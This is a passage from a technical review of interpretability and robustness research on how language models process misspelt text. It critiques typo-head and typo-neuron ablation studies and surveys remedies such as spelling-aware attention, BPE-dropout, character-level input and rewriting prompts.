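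The second head could even be a subword-merging head. Such a head might normally put 90% of its weight on the first token of the text because it has nothing to join. When a word is split in two, it might put 45% on the first token and 45% on the word's earlier piece. With eight tokens, its score would fall from 0.75 to 0.46. The method would then label it a head that considers the context widely, although it has only started to attend to the adjacent piece.

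If the researchers did add up the positions, this problem would mostly disappear. The split text has more tokens than the clean text, so its total would nearly always be higher, and Δ would compare the typo with the split text. The paper's code or a rerun with both formulas would show how many typo heads respond to the wrong letters and how many to the split.

### Three typo heads in Gemma 2 9B

Attention maps from Gemma 2 9B show what some of these heads do when "processed" is misspelt as "pbrocessed" in the earlier example, "not refined or processed". Most of the typo heads attend strongly to the start-of-text token, which acts as an attention sink, so their scores can fall when they move weight from the sink to a single word.

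Head 7 in layer 5 seems to do something like this. Tsuji and colleagues describe it as responding to connections in meaning and using synonyms to fix the typo. They report that it attends strongly to one token besides the start-of-text token, "refined". When they corrected the attention map for the length of the value vectors, the attention to the start token disappeared and the connections in meaning became clearer. This head is the best example of a typo head that uses context, but it appears to use one related word, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that typo heads do not focus on specific tokens.

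Head 11 in layer 2 attends to sentence boundaries. In their February 2025 preprint, Tsuji and colleagues state that typos damage this head and that it does not help fix them. In the published version, they leave open whether typos only disturb the head or whether it also detects them. They acknowledge that their score cannot distinguish heads that help repair typos from heads that typos disrupt.

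The third example, head 3 in layer 30, is also difficult to classify. The published paper first describes it as using local context, meaning the other pieces of the same word. After correcting for value vectors, the researchers find that it responds to relationships between sentences and also attends to unusual splits, whether or not the word contains a typo. It may therefore be a real case of the problem with the split control.

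### Switching off the typo heads

To test whether the heads matter, Tsuji and colleagues used 100 definitions to identify the 1.5% of heads with the largest Δ in each Gemma 2 model. This gave 3 heads in the 2B model, 10 in the 9B model and 22 in the 27B model. They switched these heads off and tested each model on the other 4,900 definitions, then repeated the test with the same number of random heads switched off instead.

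| Model | Heads switched off | Accuracy on clean text | Accuracy with one typo | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 100% | 86% | 14 |
| | Random heads | 87% | 80% | 7 |
| | Typo heads | 81% | 75% | 6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 100% | 93% | 7 |
| | Random heads | 80% | 76% | 4 |
| | Typo heads | 89% | 81% | 8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | None | 100% | 95% | 5 |
| | Random heads | 35% | 33% | 2 |
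| | Typo heads | 69% | 67% | 2 |

In the 9B and 27B models, switching off random heads did more damage than switching off typo heads. The preprint concluded that typo heads are less important than other heads in larger models. The published paper gives the same figures but concludes that many heads cooperate to fix typos in larger models, while a few specific heads do so in the smallest. The ablations do not test whether heads cooperate, and switching off random heads could do more damage because the task depends on them.

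If typo heads repaired typos, switching them off should lower accuracy more on misspelt text than on clean text. In the 2B model, switching them off lowered accuracy by 11 points on misspelt text and 19 points on clean text. In the 27B model, the drops were 28 and 31 points. Only the 9B model lost more accuracy on misspelt text, 12 points compared with 11 on clean text.

The accuracy gap between clean and misspelt text tends to narrow after any kind of damage, so a fairer comparison allows for this. If switching off the heads made the model fail a random share of questions, regardless of typos, accuracy would fall by the same proportion on both kinds of text. The 9B model kept 89% of its accuracy on clean text, so it should also keep 89% of its 93% on misspelt text, or 83%. It scored 81%, so 2 points of the loss might be specific to typos. The same calculation predicts 70% for the 2B model,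 which scored 75%, and 66% for the 27B model, which scored 67%. The 2B model may have done better than predicted because hard questions are probably vulnerable to both typos and ablation.

Even the 2 points in the 9B model are doubtful. In the Japanese version, the 9B model also scored 89% on clean text without its typo heads, but 84% with a typo. The results for the 2B model changed more:

| Gemma 2 2B | Random heads off: clean | Random heads off: typo | Typo heads off: clean | Typo heads off: typo |
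|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese version | 87% | 76% | 91% | 80% |
| Published version | 87% | 80% | 81% | 75% |

In the Japanese version, random heads mattered more in the 2B model too, so the claim that a few specific heads fix typos in small models depends on which set of results is right. The researchers do not explain the difference in the published paper, but they report running every experiment only once. Each group had only three heads, so changing a single head could change the outcome. Repeating the test with many random groups would show how much the results vary.

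Tsuji and colleagues attribute the smaller effect of typo heads to their strong attention to the start-of-text token, which means they contribute less to normal processing. They also suggest that all the heads may each contribute slightly to repairing typos. The first explanation seems more likely for the larger models, because heads that attend strongly to the start token copy very little information. A better comparison group would be heads in the same layers with equally strong attention to that token.

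### Setting attention to zero

According to the published paper, the researchers switched off a head by setting all its attention scores to 0. In many papers, "attention scores" means the numbers before softmax, but Tsuji and colleagues use it for weights that sum to 1. In the earlier example, a head gives "a", "you" and "neg" weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, and their values are (1, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 0). If all the weights are 0, the head's result is (0, 0) and it adds nothing. If the numbers before softmax are all 0, softmax gives each token a weight of one third, and the result is about (1, 1.33). The head is then still active and attends as broadly as possible.

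The ablation, as defined in the paper, removes the head's output. This is harsher than replacing the output with its average, because later layers may depend on a head's usual contribution even when that contribution carries no information about the particular text.

The damage was extreme in most of the other models:

| Model | Random heads off: clean | Random heads off: typo | Typo heads off: clean | Typo heads off: typo |
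|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10% | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 8% | 10% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 97% | 88% | 46% | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55% | 53% | 39% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9% | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 18% | 16% | 15% | 15% |

With random heads switched off, Llama 3.2 3B often produced fragments or endless repetition. Asked for the word "bridge", it wrote "bridge" followed by a string of "and". This happened with different random groups of heads, so an unlucky choice of heads is probably not the cause. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that the models are unstable because their training never switched components off at random, but they note that this is also true of Gemma 2, which did not break down in the same way.

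The breakdown is surprising because *Tracing Typos in LLMs* switched off every head of Llama 3.2 1B one at a time, and only one had a large effect on correcting single words. Removing about eight heads at once is a bigger change, but most random groups should contain no essential head. The ablation may have disrupted more than the selected heads, and replacing their outputs with average values would be a useful check.

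Qwen 2.5 3B is the only model in this table for which the comparison with random heads is informative. Its typo heads are clearly important, since switching them off cut accuracy on clean text to 46%, while switching off random heads left it at 97%. But the damage was not specific to typos. Accuracy on misspelt text was 41%, close to the 42% expected if the same share of answers had failed as on clean text.

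### Typo neurons

Tsuji and colleagues also looked for typo neurons. A neuron here is one entry of the vector inside an MLP layer, after the non-linear function. Its score is its average activation at the important words and at the position where the model begins its answer:

Δ = activation with typos − max(activation on clean text, activation on split text)

The typo neurons are the 0.5% of neurons with the highest Δ. The split dataset works properly here because the researchers selected only positive values, so a typo neuron must be more active on typos than on correctly spelt words split into pieces.

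Gemma 2 has many typo neurons in the first fifth of its layers, while the Llama and Qwen models have many in the last fifth. All ten models have many in the layers between. Tsuji and colleagues interpret these locations using the four stages of inference that Lad and colleagues proposed. On this view, neurons in the early and late layers fix typos using local context, and neurons in the middle layers use global context.

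No experiment tested this interpretation by changing the context. Middle layers combine information from the surrounding text, but a neuron's being in one of these layers does not show that it uses this information to repair a word. *Word Form Matters*, which varied the context, found that context made far less difference than word form.

The strongest evidence for the middle layers comes from differences between correct and wrong answers. For each Gemma 2 model, Tsuji and colleagues compared 100 definitions that it answered correctly despite a typo with 100 that it answered wrongly. In all three models, correct answers were associated with more typo neurons between 20% and 40% of the way through the network. Wrong answers were associated with more typo neurons in the early layers of the 9B and 27B models and in the middle of the 2B model. Many of Gemma's early typo neurons may therefore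 be signs of disruption, although the researchers suggest elsewhere that Gemma fixes typos in its early layers. The comparison is correlational, and part of the difference could arise because the correctly answered definitions were easier.

The neuron ablations worked in all ten models. Switching off random neurons changed accuracy by at most 3 points, except in Llama 3.2 1B, where it fell by 9 points on clean text and 8 with typos. Switching off typo neurons lowered accuracy more. The last column shows the expected accuracy with a typo if the ablation had made the same share of answers fail with and without typos.

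| Model | No ablation: typo | Typo neurons off: clean | Typo neurons off: typo | Expected: typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86% | 84% | 73% | 72% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 93% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95% | 96% | 91% | 91% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69% | 73% | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90% | 87% | 79% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 83% | 80% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 92% | 84% | 71% | 77% |
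| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 95% | 92% | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 96% | 93% | 85% | 89% |

In three of the four Qwen models and the smallest Llama model, accuracy with typos was 4 to 6 points lower than expected. This is better evidence for a role in handling typos than any of the head ablations provided. In the other six models, accuracy fell no more than expected, which fits the researchers' view that typo neurons also process grammar and word structure in normal text.

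The comparison with random neurons is somewhat unfair because Δ is a difference in raw activation. Neurons that are generally very active can have large differences, and switching them off removes more from the residual stream than switching off a typical neuron. A comparison with equally active neurons would address this. The ablation also switched off typo neurons in all layers at once, so it cannot show whether those in the middle layers matter more than the rest.

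### Evidence from 2026

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, found a similar difference between model families with another method. They averaged the residual stream over all positions in a clean text and in a damaged copy, and measured how far the two averages diverged at each layer:

divergence = 1 − cosine similarity of the two averages

In Gemma 2 9B, the divergence was large in the early layers, and 21% to 51% of it had disappeared by the last layer, depending on the type of damage. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, it started small and grew with depth. This pattern matches the location of the typo neurons, which are common in the early layers of Gemma 2 and the late layers of Llama and Qwen. The agreement makes it more likely that the model families respond to typos at different depths.

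They do not necessarily repair typos at those depths. Labiosa and colleagues also used patching, restoring the clean state at one layer at a time, and counted how many failed answers became correct. In Llama 3 8B, restoring layer 1 corrected the most answers, although the divergence was greatest much later. In Llama 3 8B and Phi-3.5, the two models with reliable patching results, divergence and recovery had a strong negative correlation across layers. However, neighbouring layers are so similar that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations. For Gemma 2 9B, even restoring every layer corrected only 60% of the failures, so its patching results are inconclusive.

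The late typo neurons in Llama and Qwen could therefore reflect disruption that built up in earlier layers. 辻 and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the late typo neurons that appeared in Gemma 2 when they added sixteen typos. The Qwen ablations suggest that at least some of the typo neurons are useful, so both explanations may be partly right.

A component could also register a typo without repairing it or being disrupted by it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) examined errors in jamo, the letters that make up a Korean syllable block. These typos shifted the models' internal representations in a recognizable way that was separate from whether the answer was wrong. A linear probe could detect the shift even for kinds of typo not in its training data. Some typo heads and neurons might carry this kind of signal.

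Zhu and colleagues provide more direct evidence about attention, including in an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. When they swapped letters in 10% of the words, the damaged tokens received 19% of the attention. When they did so in 30% of the words, that share rose to 30%. Δ could still be negative if the heads move weight from the start-of-text token to the pieces of misspelt words.

Restoring the attention pattern from the clean text made Gemma 2 9B worse at misspelt mathematics problems, as it had Llama 3.1 8B. The typos had lowered Gemma's accuracy by 22 points, and the clean pattern lowered it by about another 13. The 95% interval is wide, from less than 1 point to 36, but the harm was statistically significant in Llama and Qwen3.5-9B too. This supports part of what Tsuji and colleagues propose, since the model seems to do better when its heads can adjust to the typo. However,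 the adjustment might mostly be joining the pieces of the misspelt word, which is local context. Restoring the clean pattern separately for attention within words and attention between words would show how much the wider context contributes.

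## Making models withstand misspelt text

Typos still lower the accuracy of open models released in 2024 and 2025, even at a rate of one per ten words. Remedies can change the text, the tokenizer, the attention scores or the training data, and the evidence on attention heads suggests how much each is likely to help.

### What typos cost

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the broadest measurements, in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. They tested 18 models on text altered by a program that imitates human typing errors. The program replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard for the text's language, adds a letter, omits one, or swaps two letters typed with different hands. It alters long words more often and doesn't alter numbers. The typo rate is the number of typos divided by the number of words.

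This table gives the share of its score that each instruction-tuned model lost at a typo rate of 10%, averaged over tasks and languages:

| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1B, 7B, 13B) | 9.5% | 7.9% | about 4% |
| Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Larger models lost less in the Gemma and OLMo families, but not in Qwen3.

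Zhao and colleagues conclude that tasks requiring reasoning suffer most, while judging whether one sentence follows from another is fairly robust. Their figures for Gemma 3 4B, from tests in up to four languages, look different once guessing is taken into account:

| Task | 10% typos | 40% typos | 70% typos | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 55.8% | 49.3% | 43.2% | 33% |
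| Questions about a passage | 76.6% | 64.9% | 61.9% | 25% |
| General knowledge | 43.4% | 37.5% | 31.3% | 25% |
| School mathematics | 53.8% | 42.7% | 38.8% | near 0% |

As the typo rate rose from its lowest to its highest level, the model lost 56% of its lead over guessing on the sentence task and 28% on mathematics. The sentence task may seem robust mainly because its scores have less room to fall.

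The kind of error matters as much as the error rate. At a rate of 70%, the same model solved 38.8% of the mathematics problems with imitated typos, 16.4% with errors taken from Wikipedia's edit history and 12.0% with random edits. Some of the Wikipedia edits change the meaning of the text. If the Wikipedia or random edits also altered numbers, that could explain much of the gap, since Zhu and colleagues found typos in numbers especially harmful.

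Typos also lower scores more in some languages than in others. At a typo rate of 10%, Qwen3 lost 17.5% of its score in Bengali and 5.6% in English, and OLMo 2 lost 15.8% in Russian and 3.0% in English. Gemma 3's English score rose by 2%, which suggests that small differences in these figures mean little. The keyboard program does not cover languages such as Chinese, whose writers usually type sounds that software converts into characters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) tests Japanese models on errors from this kind of software and on ordinary typos.

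Giving models solved examples and instruction tuning them both raised scores, but neither removed the loss from typos. Typos lowered the multilingual models' scores by about as much with up to three examples as with none. The instruction-tuned Gemma models still fell from about 48% to 33% on mathematics at a typo rate of 40%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that tuning on clean requests prepares models poorly for noisy ones.

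### Adding spelling to the attention scores

Attention heads compare vectors, which may not reflect that "youneg" and "young" share most of their letters. *LEA* (2023), short for lexical-aware attention, addresses this in cross-encoders, models that read two texts together and judge, for example, whether two shop listings describe the same product. It compares the spelling of the words in one text with those in the other and uses the result to adjust attention.

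In its simplest form, an adjustment of this kind adds one term to the usual attention score:

score(*i*, *j*) = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d* + λ × *s*(*i*, *j*)

Here *s* is the similarity in spelling between the words that contain tokens *i* and *j*, and λ determines how much spelling counts. Softmax then turns the scores into weights as before.

One simple measure of similarity is the share of letter pairs that two words have in common. "Young" contains "yo", "ou", "un" and "ng", while "youneg" contains "yo", "ou", "un", "ne" and "eg". Three of the six different pairs occur in both words, so *s* is 0.5. Suppose one text says "a young swan" and the other "a youneg swan". A head at "neg" looks for a match in the first text but finds no connection, so all its scores are 0. With λ = 4, the weights change as follows:

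| Word in the first text | Similarity to "youneg" | Weight without the extra term | Weight with the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 0 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| "young" | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| "swan" | 0 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Because *s* compares whole words, the position of "you" gets the same push towards "young", and splitting the misspelling differently would not change that push.

In tests with three encoder models on five product-matching datasets, *LEA* consistently improved results on noisy text and stayed competitive on clean text. It also helped on two datasets with longer, more natural sentences. The benefit was greatest for short descriptions with little context, where spelling is often the best clue.

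*LEA*'s success is compatible with the finding by Zhu and colleagues that restoring the clean attention pattern made models worse at misspelt problems. In their experiment, the heads attended to the right positions but still copied damaged content, whereas *LEA* can direct heads to an undamaged copy of the word in the other text.

In a left-to-right model, the extra term could help mainly with repeated words, such as a name spelt correctly the first time and wrongly the second. Induction heads may fail to match these two spellings. This reliance on repetition is also the term's main limitation, because a question to a chatbot usually contains the misspelt word only once.

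Similar spelling can also mislead the model. "Friend" and "fiend" share three of six letter pairs, as do "young" and "youneg", so the model has to learn from other evidence when to discount the resemblance. The idea for *LEA* came from how typos change a word's tokens, not from research on subword-merging heads. Its results are consistent with that research but do not depend on it.

A system can also use spelling similarity before text reaches the model's first layer. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, describes Robust Encoding, which gives "bird", "brid" and "bidr" the same token, so no attention head has to join the pieces of "brid" or correct it. The first version grouped words that share a possible typo, which made the input very stable but lost too many distinctions between real words. The final version balances stability with preserving those distinctions.

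### Training on varied splits

BPE-dropout, a training method first developed for translation models, randomly skips some merges in byte-pair encoding, so the same word can produce different tokens. In the four-word dictionary from the first section, "lower" normally becomes "low" and "er". If the tokenizer skips the merge that adds "w" to "lo", the word becomes "lo", "w" and "er". If it skips the merge of "e" and "r" instead, the word becomes "low", "e" and "r". The drawback is that skipped merges leave more tokens to process during training.

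This should train merging heads on unfamiliar pieces, although the method wasn't based on knowledge of such heads. Steger and colleagues found a related benefit without any training when examples in the prompt were split as oddly as the question. But training on unusual splits of correctly spelt words doesn't teach a model to handle misspellings.

An experiment with heavier noise suggests how much of the damage this training could prevent. To discourage cheating in online exams, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted an invisible character after every character of a question. "The" then reaches the model as six tokens, three of them noise. Qwen3-30B, answering without its extended reasoning mode, solved these shares of a set of school mathematics problems:

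| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Normal tokens | 94.1% |
| One token per character, no noise | 91.4% |
| One invisible character after every character | 43.4% |

Splitting the text accounts for only 2.7 of the 50.7 points this model lost, so even perfect training on varied splits might recover little. Llama 3.1 8B could gain more, since its accuracy fell from 82.8% to 69.6% when the text was merely split into characters. Ordinary typos are much less dense than this noise, but Kaplan and colleagues' results also suggest that misspelling does more harm than splitting, since their model recovered misspelt words only about half as often as correctly spelt words split into pieces.

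Training on misspelt text is a direct way to handle misspellings, and the survey lists many translation systems that use it. According to *LEA*, the method mainly helps with errors similar to those in the training data. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models generally coped better with realistic typos than with random edits, possibly because realistic typos already appeared in their training text.

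The survey also describes methods that train a model to give a misspelling nearly the same vector as the intended word. In a study of search with misspelt questions, this training and training on misspelt examples each improved results, and combining them worked best. If the vectors also matched at the last piece of a word, later layers would not need to correct for the typo. Kaplan and colleagues measured something similar when they compared misspelt words with the original word's embedding, but the training methods came from work on word vectors and search, not from studies of attention heads.

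### Reading characters instead of subwords

A model can also read characters, or the bytes that computers use to store them, instead of subwords. A typo then doesn't change how the rest of the word is split, so "young" and "youneg" have the same tokens except for the extra "e" in the second.

When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a visible letter "A" after every character, Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2% of the mathematics problems, fewer than when they inserted two after each. The tokenizer had often joined an "A" to a neighbouring letter, so a single token held both text and noise. When the researchers forced every character to be its own token, accuracy rose to the level they expected from the other kinds of noise. The model and the text were the same, so the subword tokenizer had caused the extra loss of accuracy.

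Splitting text into characters is not enough to make a model withstand typos, though. Qwen's tokenizer already splits Bengali almost into single characters, yet typos lowered Qwen3's scores most in Bengali. The comparison is rough, because Qwen3 also scores lower in Bengali without typos and has probably seen less of it in training. The survey also lists several studies that trained character-based translation models on misspelt text, which would probably have been unnecessary if reading characters had solved the problem.

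Judging by research on attention heads, a model without subwords should also need more computation, because it has to build every word from its letters, including common words that would otherwise be single tokens. In Busigin and Pinter's experiments, longer sequences of pieces needed more layers. "Unhappiness" takes eleven tokens instead of three, so a left-to-right head must compare 66 pairs of positions within the word instead of 6. Over a long text, four times as many tokens require about sixteen times as many comparisons.

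A more radical alternative is to process text as an image. The survey describes PIXEL, a model that does this and was trained on the same data as BERT. It copes well when letters are replaced with similar-looking ones, but most typing errors are different because neighbouring keys rarely produce letters that look alike.

### Correcting the text first

If a spell-checker turns "youneg" into "young" before the tokenizer runs, the model receives the normal token and needs no special heads. According to *Typos-aware Bottlenecked Pre-training For Robust Dense Retrieval*, search models fine-tuned to handle typos were still less effective on misspelt queries than systems with a separate, state-of-the-art spell-checker.

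The disadvantage is that the model receives only the corrector's output. If the corrector changes a rare surname into a common word, the model can't use later context to recover the original letters.

The language model itself can correct the text, which keeps the original available. Zhuo and colleagues tried this on the questions that had one invisible character inserted after every character. Telling Qwen3-30B to remove the noise before answering raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and giving it one example of a cleaned-up question raised it to 78.8%. In extended reasoning mode, the instruction raised accuracy from 57.5% to 72.8%.

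The researchers also sorted the answers given without extended reasoning by whether the model had rewritten the question. Each cell shows the share of all answers, followed by the accuracy of those answers:

| Prompt | Correct rewriting | Faulty rewriting | No rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 22.4%; 93% right | 44.9%; 28% right | 32.7%; 33% right |
| Instruction to remove noise | 82.2%; 76% right | 17.2%; 28% right | 0.5%; none right |
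| One example | 87.5%; 85% right | 12.4%; 40% right | 0.1%; none right |

Zhuo and colleagues combine the first two columns and report that, without instructions, answers with any rewriting were right more often than the rest (49.6% compared with 33%). The separate figures show that the whole advantage came from correct rewriting. Part of the advantage may have arisen because the questions the model rewrote correctly were easier. When the instruction led the model to rewrite many more questions correctly, accuracy on those questions fell from 93% to 76%.

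The way attention works suggests two reasons why rewriting could help. The model writes its correction after reading the whole question, so its heads can use "swan" to interpret "youneg", which they could not do at the misspelt word itself. The correction also puts the words into normal tokens that every later position can attend to. Nobody designed the instruction with these reasons in mind, and the experiment did not test them.

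Rewriting still depends on the model recovering words internally from the damaged text. Qwen3-30B wrote "the" as one token instead of copying it letter by letter, which suggests that it had already recovered the word. With two invisible characters after every character, the instruction to rewrite raised accuracy only from 4.7% to 9.5%. Rewriting also makes answers longer. A short program that deletes invisible characters before the tokenizer runs would take less compute and be more reliable. Ordinary typos don't follow a fixed pattern, so the gains from rewriting may not carry over to them.

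### Flagging words the model failed to rebuild

Research on how models rebuild words has led more directly to two other ideas. Mehta and colleagues used it to choose new vocabulary entries, so that the tokenizer splits fewer words. This should help with correctly spelt words, but it would still split a misspelling of a newly added word.

Busigin and Pinter propose using their early-layer probe to flag words that the model has failed to rebuild, before it finishes its answer. A system that detected a failure such as "show" + "n", where Llama 2-7B seems to treat the "n" as the start of a new word, could split the word differently or ask the model to rewrite that part of the text. The check would take very little computation, because the model already calculates the vector the probe needs, and the probe adds only one dot product per word. But the check requires access to the model's internal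 state, which users of commercial systems normally don't have.

The probe has worked on correctly spelt words split into unusual pieces, not on typos. A misspelling can mislead the model in a way the probe was not built to detect. If someone types "form" instead of "from", the model may represent "form" perfectly and show no sign of error in its early layers. If a typo is split into "you" and "neg", the model could also join the pieces into a clear representation of an unknown name.

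Even for the kinds of failure the probe can detect, false alarms could be a problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model misreads 50 of 1,000 split words, and that the probe flags 90% of those and 10% of the words the model reads correctly. It would flag 45 misread words and 95 correctly read ones, so about two thirds of its warnings would be wrong.

The misspelt definitions that Tsuji and colleagues created would be a suitable test, because the correct spelling of every misspelt word is known, and so is whether the model still gave the right answer. Researchers could train the probe on some of the misspellings and check whether it predicts the model's wrong answers on the rest better than a spell-checker that flags every unknown word.
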